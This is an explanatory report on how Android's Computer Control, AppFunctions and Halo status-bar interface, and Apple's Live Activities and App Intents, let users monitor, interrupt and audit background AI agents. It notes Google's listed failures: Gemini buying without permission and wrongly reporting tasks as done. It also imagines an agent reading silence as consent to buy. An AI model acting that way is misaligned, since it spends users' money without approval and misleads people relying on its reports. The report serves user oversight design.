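# How phone operating systems show, interrupt and account for background AI agents

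## What does a background agent do on a phone, and what must its user be able to see?

A background agent is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps while its user is not watching. On a phone, the user states a goal in ordinary language. The agent then opens apps, fills in forms or calls online services to reach it, while the user does something else or puts the phone away. Phone operating systems, the software that runs apps and decides what each of them may do, developed around one person looking at one app and touching it. That person sees every step because they take it themselves. When an agent works out of sight, the operating system and the agent's app have to give the user the information they used to get by looking at the screen.

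Google began putting such an agent on widely sold phones in 2026. McCullough (2026), in *The Intelligent OS*, announced a preview in which Gemini, Google's AI assistant, works inside food-delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series and some Pixel 10 phones, starting in the United States and Korea. One of his examples was reordering groceries. In a slightly fuller version of that errand, a user tells the agent to "reorder last week's groceries, for delivery tonight" and then opens a map. The errand involves money and a deadline. The usual milk may be out of stock, last week's order may have gone to a different address, and the evening delivery slots may fill up while the agent works.

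### The agent's loop

The agent repeatedly reads the app's state, uses a model to choose the next action, performs that action and checks the result. Google's *Android Computer Control*, the developer guide to Android's framework for this kind of work, describes an assistant that repeatedly captures screenshots, infers actions from them and performs those actions as taps, swipes and text input. The guide describes no separate checking step, so the assistant has to use the next screenshot to check the last action.

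For the groceries, the agent opens the shop's app, goes to past orders, selects last week's and presses the button that copies its contents into the cart. If the next screenshot shows eleven items instead of twelve, the agent has to notice that one is missing, work out that the milk has sold out, and then choose a substitute, leave the milk out or ask the user. The address, delivery slot and checkout page then each take more rounds of the loop.

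All this takes time, partly because the agent has to wait for each screen to settle before reading it. In an independent analysis of Android's source code, utzcoz found that Android uses a timer to signal that a screen has settled: two seconds after a tap or typed text, two and a half after a swipe, and three after an app launches. Thirty taps would add a minute of waiting, on top of the model's processing time. The timer runs regardless of what is on the screen, and a note in the code marks it as temporary. On a slow connection, the signal could come before the order history has loaded, and the agent would then act on a half-empty page.

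*Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Google's help page for the feature, lists known errors that include tapping the wrong button, adding the wrong quantity, forgetting an item and buying something without permission. Gemini may also confirm that a task is done when it is not. This last error is particularly important because it is a failure of the checking step and hides any mistake that came before it.

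### On the phone, by screen automation

Screen automation means the agent operates an app by reading its screen and tapping and typing as a person would. An early Google prototype, shown as part of its experimental assistant Project Astra, did this on the phone's real screen. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) explains that the agent occupied the phone while it worked and that an incoming call or an alarm could derail it. The user could not have opened a map, for example, while the agent was working.

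Computer Control avoids the problem by using a virtual display, a screen that exists only in software. A system service called the Virtual Device Manager has been able to create these displays since Android 13, released in 2022, and Google first used it for things like streaming a phone's apps to a laptop. An app on a virtual display runs normally, but nobody sees it unless other software shows it. According to Google's *Recommended practices*, part of Android's technical documentation, virtual displays have extra restrictions because any app can create one without making it visible to the user.

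An agent's session starts with a request, which Google says can come only from an assistant that the phone's maker has preinstalled and that holds a special permission. The request can name up to six apps, which the assistant will use one after another. Android shows the user a permission dialog and, if the user agrees, starts the grocery app on the virtual display and lets the assistant capture its screen and send it input. According to utzcoz's code analysis, Android creates a virtual touchscreen, keyboard and direction pad for the session, switches off animations, hides the on-screen keyboard and prevents the hidden display from taking input focus from the app the user is using. The map stays in front and keeps responding. A session cannot begin while the phone is locked, but Android Authority found that the assistant can ask for the virtual display to stay unlocked after the phone locks,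 so the order can continue while the phone is in the user's pocket.

According to Google's launch announcement, *Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android* (2026), the app runs in a "secure, virtual window" and Gemini can reach a limited set of apps but not the rest of the device. Sameer Samat, the president of Android, also said that the agent cannot leave its container to use other apps, in an interview reported in Android Authority's *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work* (2026). The source code mostly supports this, but utzcoz found two sets of rules in it. The strict set admits only the apps named in the request, while an older set admits every app except the one that handles permission prompts. A software switch selects between them, and the source code alone does not show how that switch is set on a particular Galaxy or Pixel. Even the strict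 rules restrict only which apps the agent can use, not what it does inside them. In the grocery app, the agent works with the user's existing account and order history, and the container would not stop it from ordering twelve bags of flour.

The two accounts disagree about how many sessions can be active at once. Google allows one, whereas the code that utzcoz read permits five. Both could be right if retail phones set a stricter limit than the source code does, though neither account confirms this. The limit matters for the interface, since one session needs a single indicator and five would need something closer to a queue.

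To let the user watch, Android makes a second virtual display that mirrors the agent's. According to Android Authority, if the user viewed the agent's display directly, resizing the view could change that display's dimensions, which can make an app restart in the middle of the order. The copy can be any size, and Android translates the user's touches to the matching points on the original. *Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission* (Pal, 2025), a code change by a Google engineer, supports this part of the account, since it lets software with the agent permission create mirror displays. The user opens the view by tapping a button labelled "View progress".

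The operating system is well placed to observe screen automation. e Foundation's *Move the core computer control logic to system server*, a copy of another Android code change, moves the central logic from the assistant's app into the system and leaves the app a minimal interface for a limited set of operations. Android therefore handles each tap and each piece of typed text, and can track which app is open on the virtual display and since when. But it handles a tap only as a point on the screen. To tell that the tap meant "chose oat milk instead", Android would need to interpret the screen, as the agent does. Being able to observe these actions also doesn't mean that Android stores them. utzcoz found that the system tracks which apps are under automation and tells the home screen about them, but lists no lasting log of individual taps.

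A research system called AOHP, the Android Open Harness Project, also separates apps from the physical screen, and goes further. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *AOHP* that conventional phone systems tie an app's life to the display. Their modified version of Android gives agents lightweight virtual displays for independent jobs and for jobs that are mostly waiting. It also gives them simplified descriptions of app screens and a buffer that saves short-lived notifications. One of their test tasks would be awkward on a single screen that someone else is using. The agent has to text a colleague to ask which room a meeting is in, change the meeting's time while waiting, and add the room when the reply arrives.

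Zhao and colleagues ran the same agent on AOHP and on ordinary Android, using 30 tasks they designed themselves. On AOHP, average completion, with partial credit, rose from 54.44% to 75.56%, and the number of fully solved tasks rose from 13 to 20. They chose tasks that exercise the abilities they had added, and they tested all of AOHP's changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the virtual displays contributed. Even on AOHP, the agent did not fully complete a third of the tasks, which matters to a user as much as the improvement. Zhao and colleagues require explicit confirmation before a purchase. They leave to future work how to design approvals that people can understand without constant interruption, and how the agent and user should share memory and processing power.

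### On the phone, through app functions

An app function is an action that an app lets an agent call directly, without using the screen. Android's version, AppFunctions, requires Android 16 or later. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, a developer marks a function in the app's code and describes in plain language what it does. A software library turns the description into a file, which Android indexes. The agent searches the index, picks a function and calls it with the details filled in. One of Google's example functions takes a list of ingredients and returns the user's shopping list with those ingredients added. If the grocery shop offered a similar function for repeating an order, the agent could replace thirty taps with one call and get back a list of items instead of a picture of them.

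Only authorized system assistants may call the functions of other apps, and developers who want Gemini to use theirs have to go through a preview programme. Gemini can therefore call functions in only some apps, and it uses screen automation for the rest. The user does not choose the method. According to Google's help page, if Gemini can complete a task through a connected app, one linked to it directly, it does so instead of operating the screen. The same grocery request may produce a live view of the shop's app one week and nothing to watch the next, because the shop has added a connection in between.

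Android gets more information from these calls than from taps. utzcoz traced each call through the system, which verifies the caller's identity, its permission and any employer's policy before passing the request to the target app. The request includes the function's name and details in a form the system can read, such as "add milk and eggs". The log keeps seven days of entries with the agent, the target app, the time, the duration and a label for the kind of interaction, but the columns that utzcoz lists include none for the function or the items. It could therefore show that Gemini used the grocery app for half a second at six o'clock, but not whether Gemini ordered anything.

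### On a remote server

A background agent can also run outside the phone. Google's *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026) introduced Gemini Spark in May as a personal agent that runs in the cloud and keeps working after the user locks the phone. In the same announcement, Google connected Gemini to Instacart, a grocery-delivery service, and said Spark would be able to use such connections within weeks. In October, Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google was merging the agent into the ordinary Gemini chat. A month later, Bonggolto (2026) reported in *Google just made its best Gemini agent free* that Google had made the agent free. Spark began as a feature for subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan and is now becoming available to many more people.

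Spark could order the groceries through a direct exchange between Google's servers and the shop's, or by operating the shop's website in a remote browser. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives a limit of 15 running tasks and describes a work panel that lists completed, current and planned steps, along with the files the agent read or changed. On a desktop computer, Spark may work in the user's own Chrome browser. If the user closes the computer before the task ends, Spark may continue it in a remote browser.

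Hardly anything happens on the phone itself. The grocery app never opens, there is no virtual display to mirror, and Android can observe only the Gemini app exchanging data with a server and posting notifications. Every line in the work panel is agent-written status, meaning that the agent's own app supplies the text or icon describing the work. The system record, which contains only what the operating system itself observed, is nearly empty for an order placed by Spark. The agent with the most detailed progress display of the three is therefore the one the phone is least able to check.

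### The interface's four jobs

Google asks two things of the person with the map. The launch announcement promises that Gemini's background work leaves people free to keep using their phones. The help page for screen automation, in which Google calls monitoring the most important protection against risk, also makes the user responsible for whatever Gemini does, unexpected purchases included. Both can hold only if the phone lets people supervise work that they are not looking at. That gives the interface four jobs:

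- Show current work. The user should be able to tell that an agent is running, on which task and in which app, and whether it is advancing, waiting or stuck.
- Carry agent requests, the mid-task messages that ask for information, a choice or approval. The question about the sold-out milk has to reach the user, and the answer has to get back while there are still delivery slots.
- Let the user stop the agent or take over. In a takeover the user operates the app in the agent's place, for instance to enter a password, with or without handing the task back.
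- Account for actions and costs. Afterwards the user should be able to find out what the agent did, in which apps, and what it spent in money, battery, data and usage allowance.

Even a short errand can use a lot of tokens, the fragments of text in which model providers measure use. On ordinary Android, Zhao and colleagues counted 7.1 million tokens across the 11 tasks that their agent solved on both systems, or roughly 650,000 for each task of about three minutes.

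A spinner, the small turning symbol that apps show while something loads, shows only that a process has not ended. It looks the same whether the agent is comparing delivery slots, has opened the wrong order, or has reached a sign-in page and cannot continue without the user. People accept spinners for loading pages because a page arrives within seconds and needs no decisions from them. Android Halo, a space in the status bar where an agent shows its state and messages, is Google's attempt to provide more information in a similar amount of room.

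A single notification at the end works better where the agent stops short of buying, because the user can check the cart before paying. Google's launch image shows one for a restaurant order: "I've prepared your order. Complete it in the DoorDash app." Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes grocery carts the same way, with the final confirmation left to the user. But a cart shows only the outcome, so a user who doesn't remember last week's list won't notice that the agent swapped one brand for another. If the agent wrongly concludes that it has finished, the notification will be wrong too. A notification at the end can also come too late when the task has a deadline. A user who learns at nine in the evening that the milk is sold out can still correct the cart, but orders for that night's delivery may have closed at eight.

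## How does Android show that an agent is working?

Android's status bar, the thin strip along the top of the screen, shows information that people want in every app: the time, the battery level, the signal and small icons for waiting notifications. Google plans to show an agent's work there too, through Android Halo. Two earlier features use the status bar to show activity that the user cannot otherwise see. Android itself detects camera and microphone use and displays an indicator, while apps write the progress notifications known as Live Updates.

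### Camera indicators and Live Updates

Since Android 12, released in 2021, a green icon has appeared in the upper right corner whenever an app uses the camera or microphone. It soon shrinks to a dot. Users can pull down the panel at the top of the screen and tap the icon to see which app is responsible. Apps reach the camera and microphone through the operating system, so Android can detect when each use begins and ends. Android draws the icon itself, and apps cannot restyle it or switch it off. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a test version of Android 17 replaced the wide, pill-shaped camera and location indicators with slimmer ones.

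The indicator is reliable partly because it conveys so little. A green dot shows that an app is using the camera or microphone, but not what the app is recording or why.

Live Updates convey much more, because the app supplies the text and a progress bar, which it can divide into stages. *The First Beta of Android 16* (McCullough, 2025) announced this kind of notification, which suits activities with a clear beginning and end, such as a taxi ride or a food delivery. Android displays the notification prominently and can show a short version in the status bar.

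A Live Update works well once the grocery shop's courier sets off, because the route has an end and the bar can fill as the van gets closer. It works less well for the agent's part of the errand. When the agent opens last week's order, some items may be out of stock or the shop may require a password, so there is no known total against which to measure progress.

Google previewed Android Halo on 19 May 2026, at its annual developer conference. According to Google's short announcement, *Stay in sync with your agent with Android Halo*, the agent's status appears at the top of the screen when the agent takes on a task, goes into "live mode" or sends a message. On stage, Google called Halo a "dedicated home base for agents on your phone" (Droid Life, 2026). In the video, 9to5Google (2026) could make out only a glowing circle in the upper left corner that turns into Gemini's sparkle symbol.

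In the interview that Android Authority reported in July, Samat said that agents would use the space to ask questions and present results as well as give updates, and that the user could minimize Gemini's window to the status bar while it operates an app. Halo therefore has a fixed place in the status bar, like the camera indicator, but an app writes its contents, as with a Live Update.

### Release and supported phones

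Halo had probably not reached the public by 4 December 2026. Samat had promised, in a post reproduced in FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026), that it would "officially launch later this year with an update to Android 17". The most likely update was Android 17 QPR2, a quarterly release that Google began sending to Pixel phones on 10 November. A detailed account of its changes in the Indian newspaper Mint does not mention Halo. It does list new status bar settings and a privacy page for agents, which Android Authority had seen in a test version and interpreted as preparation for Halo.

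Google released a set of new Pixel features alongside QPR2. These brought background errands such as grocery orders to the Pixel 10 series, except the Pixel 10a, in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, according to Financial Express' *Google November 2026 Pixel Drop* (2026). Halo is also missing from that article and from the seven features in Google's *December Android Drop*, published on 1 December. A day later, Kellen (2026), in *2026 December Pixel Update Available for Your Pixel Phone*, expected that month's Pixel update to be a security patch. The first test version of Android 18 followed, with changes mostly for developers (Kellen, 2026, *Android 18 Goes Official*).

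Feature lists leave things out, so they don't rule out a quiet release of Halo to a few phones. That seems unlikely, though, because Google unveiled Halo at its main event of the year.

The programming interface, meaning the commands apps would use to work with Halo, is further along. Google's *Class android.app.Notification* (2026), a list of changes generated on 28 August, places the related notification settings in version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, where 37 stands for Android 17. Bhutani received a late test version of QPR2 within days of that date (*I downloaded Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4*, 2026), so the November release very likely contains the commands.

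A phone can have the commands without supporting the feature, so an app checks by calling `isAgentTaskFeatureSupported`, which returns false if the phone's configuration lacks the feature. Android Authority's *Worried about status bar clutter with Android Halo* (2026) describes a July test build in which Google had already prepared a message for such phones: "The Agent Task feature is not supported on this device." A Pixel 6a can install QPR2 but might not support the feature. In its May preview, Google named no models and said only that Halo would offer more on its "most advanced devices", those with Gemini Intelligence, the package of AI features that includes background errands.

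### The programming interface

Google's reference pages appear to describe Halo under the name "agent task". They never mention Halo, but the place and purpose match, and the July test build uses the same name in the settings for Halo's icon. An app updates the space with a single method, `setAgentTask`. Google's *StatusBarManager*, the reference page for Android's status bar controls, documents this method and the checks that an app should make first. Each request carries an `AgentTaskUpdate`, which can contain a lasting state, a short event or both.

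The state, `AgentTaskState`, is an icon that stays in the status bar until the app sends another. It comes with a written description and, optionally, an action that Android performs when the user taps it. According to Google's *AgentTaskState*, the icon should have a single colour, which Android tints for contrast, so an agent cannot use red for trouble and green for success. The icon can be animated, and Google recommends keeping animations under three seconds. An app can ask for an animation to repeat, but Android sets the number of repetitions based on battery life and the condition of the system. An animation finishes before the next icon replaces it, unless the app marks the new state as one that may interrupt. Android adds the app's name to the description and may hide the description in what Google calls "sensitive contexts".

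The event, `AgentTaskEvent`, is a brief message that may cover the state icon while it is on the screen. It can contain text, icons on either side of the text, and a background image, but it must have text or an icon. Google's *AgentTaskEvent* warns that Android may shorten the text or leave out icons when there is too little room, so an agent should put the important words first. "Milk sold out, choose a replacement" would be clearer when cut short than "While reordering last week's groceries, I noticed that the milk is sold out".

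To use `setAgentTask`, an app must declare a default screen in its manifest, the file that lists its components, and label that screen `AGENT_TASK_MAIN`. The declaration supplies the static default icon that the space shows between tasks and specifies which screen Android opens when the user taps it.

After each request, Android returns an `AgentTaskOutcome` with two true-or-false fields. `isStateChanged` is true if the new state took effect, and `isEventShown` is true if the message appeared in the status bar.

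An agent may also post an ordinary notification about the same task. That would put two icons for one task in the status bar, so Google added two flags that an app can set to make the notification less visible without removing it. `FLAG_AGENT_TASK_INTERACTION_HIDE_STATUS_BAR_ICON` removes the duplicate icon. `FLAG_AGENT_TASK_INTERACTION_HIDE_VISUAL_ALERTS` suppresses the notification's visual alerts, presumably including the banner over the current app.

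App developers also have to distinguish between leaving the state or event out of an update and sending no update. An update with an event but no state leaves the current icon in place, and an update with neither changes nothing. Calling `setAgentTask` with no update, a "null" request, resets the space to its default and immediately cancels any animation or message still in progress.

### The grocery order, call by call

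The table shows how the grocery order moves through these calls while the user looks at a map. The icons and wording are invented, since Google lets the agent's app choose both.

| Moment | What the agent's app sends | What appears above the map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Nothing; the manifest supplies the default | The agent's usual icon, not moving |
| The user gives the order | State: moving basket. Event: "Reordering groceries" | The message, then the basket |
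| The milk is sold out | State: question mark, allowed to interrupt the basket. Event: "Milk sold out, choose a replacement" | The message, then the question mark |
| The user picks oat milk | State: moving basket | The basket |
| The cart is ready | State: tick. Event: "Cart ready, pay by 8 pm" | The message, then the tick |
| The user has opened the cart | A null request | The agent's usual icon |

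To ask about the milk, the app needs to send a new state as well as an event. If it sent only the event, the message would disappear after a short time and the basket would return, as though the agent had gone back to shopping. Google's *AgentTaskUpdate* guarantees that when an app sends both together, the space shows the correct state after the message. The question mark then stays until the app replaces it, so someone who missed the message can still see that something has changed.

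The words may never appear. Android can drop an event if the app sends many of them in a short period, if something more critical needs the space, or if the user has hidden the status bar. A full-screen map could hide the status bar during navigation. `isEventShown` would then return false, and the agent's app would have to ask about the milk another way, such as with an ordinary notification.

The order of the calls therefore matters. Suppose the app posts its notification first and sets both flags, expecting Halo to deliver the message. If Android then drops the event, the flags will also have suppressed the visual alerts that would have replaced it, and the question stays in the notification list until the user happens to look there. It would be safer for the app to send the event, wait for the outcome, and then decide whether to set the flags.

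A true result is also weak evidence of whether the user saw the message. Google's *AgentTaskOutcome* defines `isEventShown` as meaning that the event has been displayed in the status bar, but the phone may have been face down on a table. An agent that treated "displayed" as "read", and took silence as consent, could buy oat milk for someone who never saw the question. A tap is better evidence because it opens the agent's app, which can then detect that the user has responded to something. Without a tap, the user may have missed the message, or may have seen it and decided to finish with the map first.

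Halo's published interface only partly supports FutureFive's description of it as a way to respond without leaving the current screen. It has no reply buttons or text field, and tapping the icon or message opens a screen in the agent's app, where the user answers. Android can give the app the icon's exact position on the display, so a developer could perhaps open a small panel beneath it and leave most of the current screen visible. On some phones, tapping may do nothing. An app can check this by calling `isAgentTaskLaunchSupported`, and if that returns false, Android ignores all the tap actions.

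An app has to delay the null request at the end of an order. If it announces "Cart ready, pay by 8 pm" and immediately resets the space, it could erase the message before anyone reads it.

The table also covers only an agent with one task. If an app sends several requests together, the last one takes precedence. Spark can run several tasks at once, but the space holds only one state. An icon showing that a flight search has begun could therefore replace a question about milk, even though the search needs nothing from the user and the milk has a deadline. Android cannot rank the two by urgency because an `AgentTaskUpdate` has no field for it. The agent's app has to keep its own queue, choose which task the icon shows, and restore the question mark after any less important update. With several agents' apps, the problem would be harder because no app would have information about what the others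 were waiting for.

### What the agent's app controls

Android shows the green camera dot when it detects an app using the camera, whereas the Halo icon, such as a basket, is a picture sent by the agent's app. The two may look equally official to someone glancing at the top of the screen, but the interface has no step for checking the agent's status against Android's own system record. If an agent wrongly marks an order as complete, an error that Google lists for Gemini, it will send a tick and Android will display it.

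The icon may also remain after the work has stopped. A state lasts until the app sends another, and Google's reference pages give no expiry time. If the agent's app crashed while comparing delivery slots, the basket icon could remain unless Android removes it in a way those pages don't describe. The green dot avoids this problem because it depends on the camera being in use.

Movement is also an unreliable sign that an agent is working. Android may stop a repeating animation to save the battery while the agent carries on, and an animation can keep looping while the agent is stuck on a half-loaded page. This can mislead people, who tend to read a moving icon as a sign of work and a still one as a sign of trouble. The default icon never moves, so once Android has stopped the basket's animation, only the icon's shape distinguishes a working agent from an idle one.

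Letting the agent's app write the status still makes sense, because only the agent can report details such as the milk having sold out. Android cannot interpret an agent's taps and detects hardly any of Spark's remote work. An indicator based only on the system record could show that an agent was operating the grocery app, but it would show nothing for the same order placed in the cloud.

Android could show its own record of an agent's activity beside the agent's description, though the reference pages don't describe such a display. Android already tracks which apps are under automation, so it could show a mark for as long as a session runs and let the agent supply the text beside it. The agent's app could then get the text wrong but could not remove the mark. Cloud agents would have no mark, which would at least show users that they have only the agent's account.

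They also lack three fields that would matter to someone supervising an agent, at least in the versions dated 28 August and 2 September 2026.

Android has no standard state for "waiting for you". An agent can show a question mark, a raised hand or a bell, but Android handles each as an ordinary image. A person who changes agents may therefore have to learn new symbols. Android also cannot treat a blocked agent differently from a busy one, for example by repeating the message or by keeping a less important update from replacing the question mark.

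The interface has no stop action either. A state or an event can have one tap action, which should open a screen. If an agent put a square, the usual symbol for "stop", at the end of its message, tapping it would do the same thing as tapping the rest of the message. To stop an agent that has opened the wrong order, the user has to open the agent's app and find the control there. The agent may keep tapping in the meantime.

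Android has no field for cost. An agent can include "$84" in the text of a message, but Android treats this as plain text, so it cannot add the amount to other spending or warn the user when the total passes a limit. The same applies to the battery charge, data and usage allowance that a task uses.

Google may fill some of these gaps with the "additional capabilities" it has promised for phones with Gemini Intelligence. If it does, it matters whether other companies' agents will get them too.

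### Access for rival agents

An app can call `canSetAgentTask` to check whether it may use the space. According to Google, a true result means that the app is currently able to send requests and has the user's permission to do so. The app must also have declared its default screen. An Android device can have several user accounts, and the app can change the space only for the person currently using the phone.

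These rules don't specify whether any app with an agent qualifies or only the one the user has chosen as the phone's assistant. Google's wording suggests that only one agent qualifies. The settings in the July test build refer to "the assistant agent", and Samat spoke of "your agent of choice, Gemini or other agents". If so, someone who uses Gemini for groceries and another company's agent for travel might have to choose which one appears in the status bar.

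The authorization is probably a switch. In the July build, Android Authority found an option labelled "Show assistant agent in status bar", with a note that it covers updates about the agent's state and tasks. QPR2 added a page of status bar settings. Mint's account of the page lists a choice of all, priority or no notification icons, and controls for the battery, mute and vibration indicators, but no switch for an agent.

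If Google releases the switch in that form, anyone who uses it to tidy the screen will also lose the messages, including the one about the milk, while the agent goes on working. The agent's app could fall back on ordinary notifications, but a user who has also turned off all notification icons would see no trace of the agent in the strip. Android's ordinary settings offer no such switch for the camera dot, since the dot exists partly to reveal activity that an app might otherwise hide. Google seems to regard the agent's icon as a convenience, which is easier to defend if another part of the phone reliably shows that an agent is active.

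The dispute over rivals began with two statements Google made in May. Samat wrote that a programming interface would let Halo "work with whatever agent you choose". In the official preview, Google made a narrower promise of support for Gemini Spark "and other supported agents". If Google decides which agents to support, users can choose only among those.

Android Authority's *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become* (2026) took up this difference in July. It pointed out that Google had documented no way for users to select another company's agent and had not explained what technical, security or contractual conditions such an agent would have to meet. It also argued that a permanent status bar icon would constantly remind people to use AI, and that Google would naturally prefer them to use its own. It further complained that Spark required a subscription costing $99.99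 a month, but Google has since made the agent free.

The reference pages that Google published by September address part of this criticism. They show outside developers how to declare a default icon, send a state and check for permission, and none of the commands are specific to Gemini. They still don't describe how a user would select a rival agent.

A rival also needs access to apps, which matters more than access to the status bar. Because Android reserves screen automation and app functions for preinstalled or authorized assistants, an independent agent could appear in Halo and still be unable to open the grocery app on the phone. It would have to work from a remote server, as Spark does, and use the icon to report on an order placed there. An Android Authority article makes a similar point about Gmail, Calendar and Maps, which Spark can use from the start and Google may or may not open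 to others on the same terms.

In the European Union, access of this kind is also a legal matter. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, requires Google to let rival services work with the same Android features as its own services, free of charge. In January 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, opened proceedings to specify what Google must do about the Android features Gemini relies on. Google had not yet shown Halo then. But if Gemini can do things in the status bar that another company's agent cannot, that is the kind of difference the rule addresses. The same would apply to the preinstalled assistant's control over other apps.

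## How do Apple and other phone makers show an agent's work?

Apple's assistant, Siri, performs tasks using actions that apps make available to it. Apple released iOS 27, the current version of the iPhone's operating system, on 14 September 2026 (Pandey, *iOS 27 arrives with a smarter Siri and fixes you’ll actually notice*, 2026). It released a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, the same day and added more languages on 26 October. Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later.

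Apple (2026) announced the new Siri in June with examples such as drafting an email, or editing a set of photos and sharing them. Siri can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen. Unlike Gemini on Android, it does not tap through apps in any of Apple's examples. MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a guide to the June test version, explains that Siri can use another company's app only if the developer has added support for these actions, which Android calls app functions. The iPhone therefore has no virtual display for the user to watch, and Siri cannot press the wrong button in a grocery app. It also cannot order from a shop whose app lacks this support. Siri could probably find last week's confirmation email from such a shop and copy the items into a note, but the user would have to place the order.

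There is little to show during a short request. The user swipes down from the top of the screen and types or speaks. MacRumors' *Siri* describes an animation that plays while the assistant works. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations. For longer work, iOS uses Live Activities, which Apple created well before it had an agent, for things like deliveries and football matches.

### Live Activities and the Dynamic Island

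A Live Activity is a small display that an app keeps up to date while something is in progress. It appears on the Lock Screen and, on iPhones that have one, in the Dynamic Island, the black pill-shaped area around the front camera. According to Apple's main guide for developers, *Displaying live data with Live Activities*, the app supplies the text, pictures, numbers and layout, with a version for each place the display can appear. iOS chooses the version and its size. The app can send at most four kilobytes of data, about a page of plain text.

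When one Live Activity is running, the Dynamic Island shows a compact version with one element on each side of the camera. For the grocery order, that could be a basket on the left and "9 of 12" on the right. Touching and holding it opens an expanded version with room for sentences and buttons. The expanded version also opens briefly when the app sends an important update, so a question about sold-out milk could appear over the map and then shrink again. iOS 27 adds a style that fits more information into the Dynamic Island when the phone is on its side, according to Apple's *Live Activities essentials*. That would suit someone following a map in a car.

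A Live Activity can include buttons and switches, but each has to run an app intent, Apple's name for an action that an app has declared to the system. Apple's example is a button for checking in at a restaurant when collecting a takeaway. An agent's app could offer buttons labelled "Oat milk" and "Leave it out", so the user could answer without leaving the map. In the published version of Android Halo, a tap can only open a screen. A Live Activity has no text field, so the user still has to open the app to type an answer. The buttons also do nothing in CarPlay, Apple's display for cars.

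Live Activities also handle some cases that Halo leaves to the agent's app. An app running several tasks can give each a relevance score, and iOS shows the one with the highest score in the Dynamic Island. A question about milk with a score of 100 would replace a flight search with a score of 50. The app can also set a stale date, after which iOS marks the content as out of date and the display can warn the user, even if the app crashed while comparing delivery slots. With or without a stale date, iOS ends every Live Activity after eight hours, although the last version may stay on the Lock Screen for another four.

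The relevance score works only within one app. When several apps have Live Activities, iOS chooses two and shrinks each to a small symbol. Someone waiting for a taxi and following a match may therefore see no sign of the grocery agent in the Dynamic Island, even if the agent needs an answer. An alert would still briefly open the expanded view, but a user who missed it would have to look at the Lock Screen.

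Removing a Live Activity does not stop the work behind it. In Apple's example, a person swipes away the display for a pizza delivery and the pizza still comes. This makes sense because the shop has already accepted the order. But a user who notices that an agent has the wrong order and swipes away the display may think they have cancelled the order, when they have only hidden the display.

In a 2024 version of its design guidelines, Apple recommended that apps use Live Activities for tasks that have a clear start and end and last no more than eight hours. Ordering tonight's groceries fits that description, but "buy flour when the price drops" does not, because the agent might wait for weeks.

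### How an app intent reports progress

An app intent can run from Siri, the iPhone's search screen, a widget button or Shortcuts, an app in which people build their own sequences of actions. An intent normally has 30 seconds to finish. In Apple's *Discover new capabilities in the App Intents framework*, a developer talk about the 2026 releases, an engineer describes an action that uploads travel photos to a shared album. The action kept failing because large photos took too long to upload.

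iOS 27 adds a type called `LongRunningIntent` for such cases. The developer puts the slow work inside a function called `performBackgroundTask`, sets the total number of steps and increases a counter as each step finishes. iOS uses those numbers to create a Live Activity, and the developer doesn't have to design one. It has a title, a subtitle and a progress bar, according to Crosley, in *App Intents in iOS 27*, a developer's account of the framework. It also has a stop button.

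The counter lets iOS detect some failures. Apple's *LongRunningIntent* reference page requires regular progress reports and warns that the system can end a task that does not provide them, so a frozen action should eventually lose its progress bar. But iOS receives only the numbers, so it cannot detect an app that reports step nine of twelve while the cart is still empty.

A developer can also add `CancellableIntent`, which lets the action clean up before it ends. iOS gives the app the reason for the cancellation, such as the user pressing stop, time running out or the phone needing its resources for something else. A grocery app could then empty a half-filled cart and release the delivery slot. Because `CancellableIntent` is optional, another shop's app might stop without cleaning up and leave seven of the twelve items in the cart.

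Suppose the shop offers a "repeat order" action and the user asks Siri to run it. The shop's app, not Siri, writes the progress text, and iOS only displays it. This is an advantage over status written by an agent, because the app has the actual cart and doesn't need to work out its contents from a screenshot. The app could still report the wrong thing, but that would be an ordinary software bug, which the shop can reproduce and fix.

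The progress bar covers only one action in one app, though, while people tend to think of the whole errand. If the user asks Siri to reorder the groceries and then text a flatmate the delivery time, the bar would show only the order. According to an Apple engineer in Apple's *Handling Long-Running Background Actions and Network Sync in App Intents*, Siri may also set its own limit on how long it waits for an action's result. The bar could then reach 100% after Siri had stopped waiting, and the flatmate might never get the text.

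### How an app intent asks a question

Since Apple introduced the App Intents framework in 2022, a running action has been able to ask the user for a missing value, offer a choice or request confirmation. The shop's app could ask for a delivery time, offer three kinds of milk and request confirmation before it charges the user's card.

An action can also show a snippet, a small panel with its own buttons. Apple suggests using one to adjust a food order before sending it to the restaurant. In Apple's demonstration, an action finds the nearest landmark, the presenter taps a heart to save it as a favourite, and the panel updates at once. For the groceries, the snippet could list twelve items with the milk crossed out, and show a button for oat milk and the new total. The user would then approve the shop's own list and price instead of an agent's summary.

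Asking the user a question during a long-running action is riskier, because iOS can end a task that stops reporting progress, and the action has no progress to report while it waits for the user to choose a milk. The page for `LongRunningIntent` describes no state for "waiting for the user". It would be safer for the shop's app to check the stock and then ask all its questions before starting the slow part, but that would not help if the milk sold out halfway through.

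### Other companies' agents on the iPhone

Any developer can use Live Activities, and the app doesn't have to be running. Apple's *Starting and updating Live Activities with ActivityKit push notifications* explains how a company's server can start, update and end one. An agent that runs in the cloud and orders groceries could therefore show its progress in the Dynamic Island, with a stop button if its developer adds one. Users can turn off Live Activities for individual apps, and they don't have to choose a single agent for the whole phone.

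A rival assistant could show its work in the same place as Siri's longer tasks, but it probably couldn't call the shop's "repeat order" action. Apple's overview of App Intents lists Siri, search, Shortcuts, widgets and other parts of Apple's own system as places where an app's actions can run.

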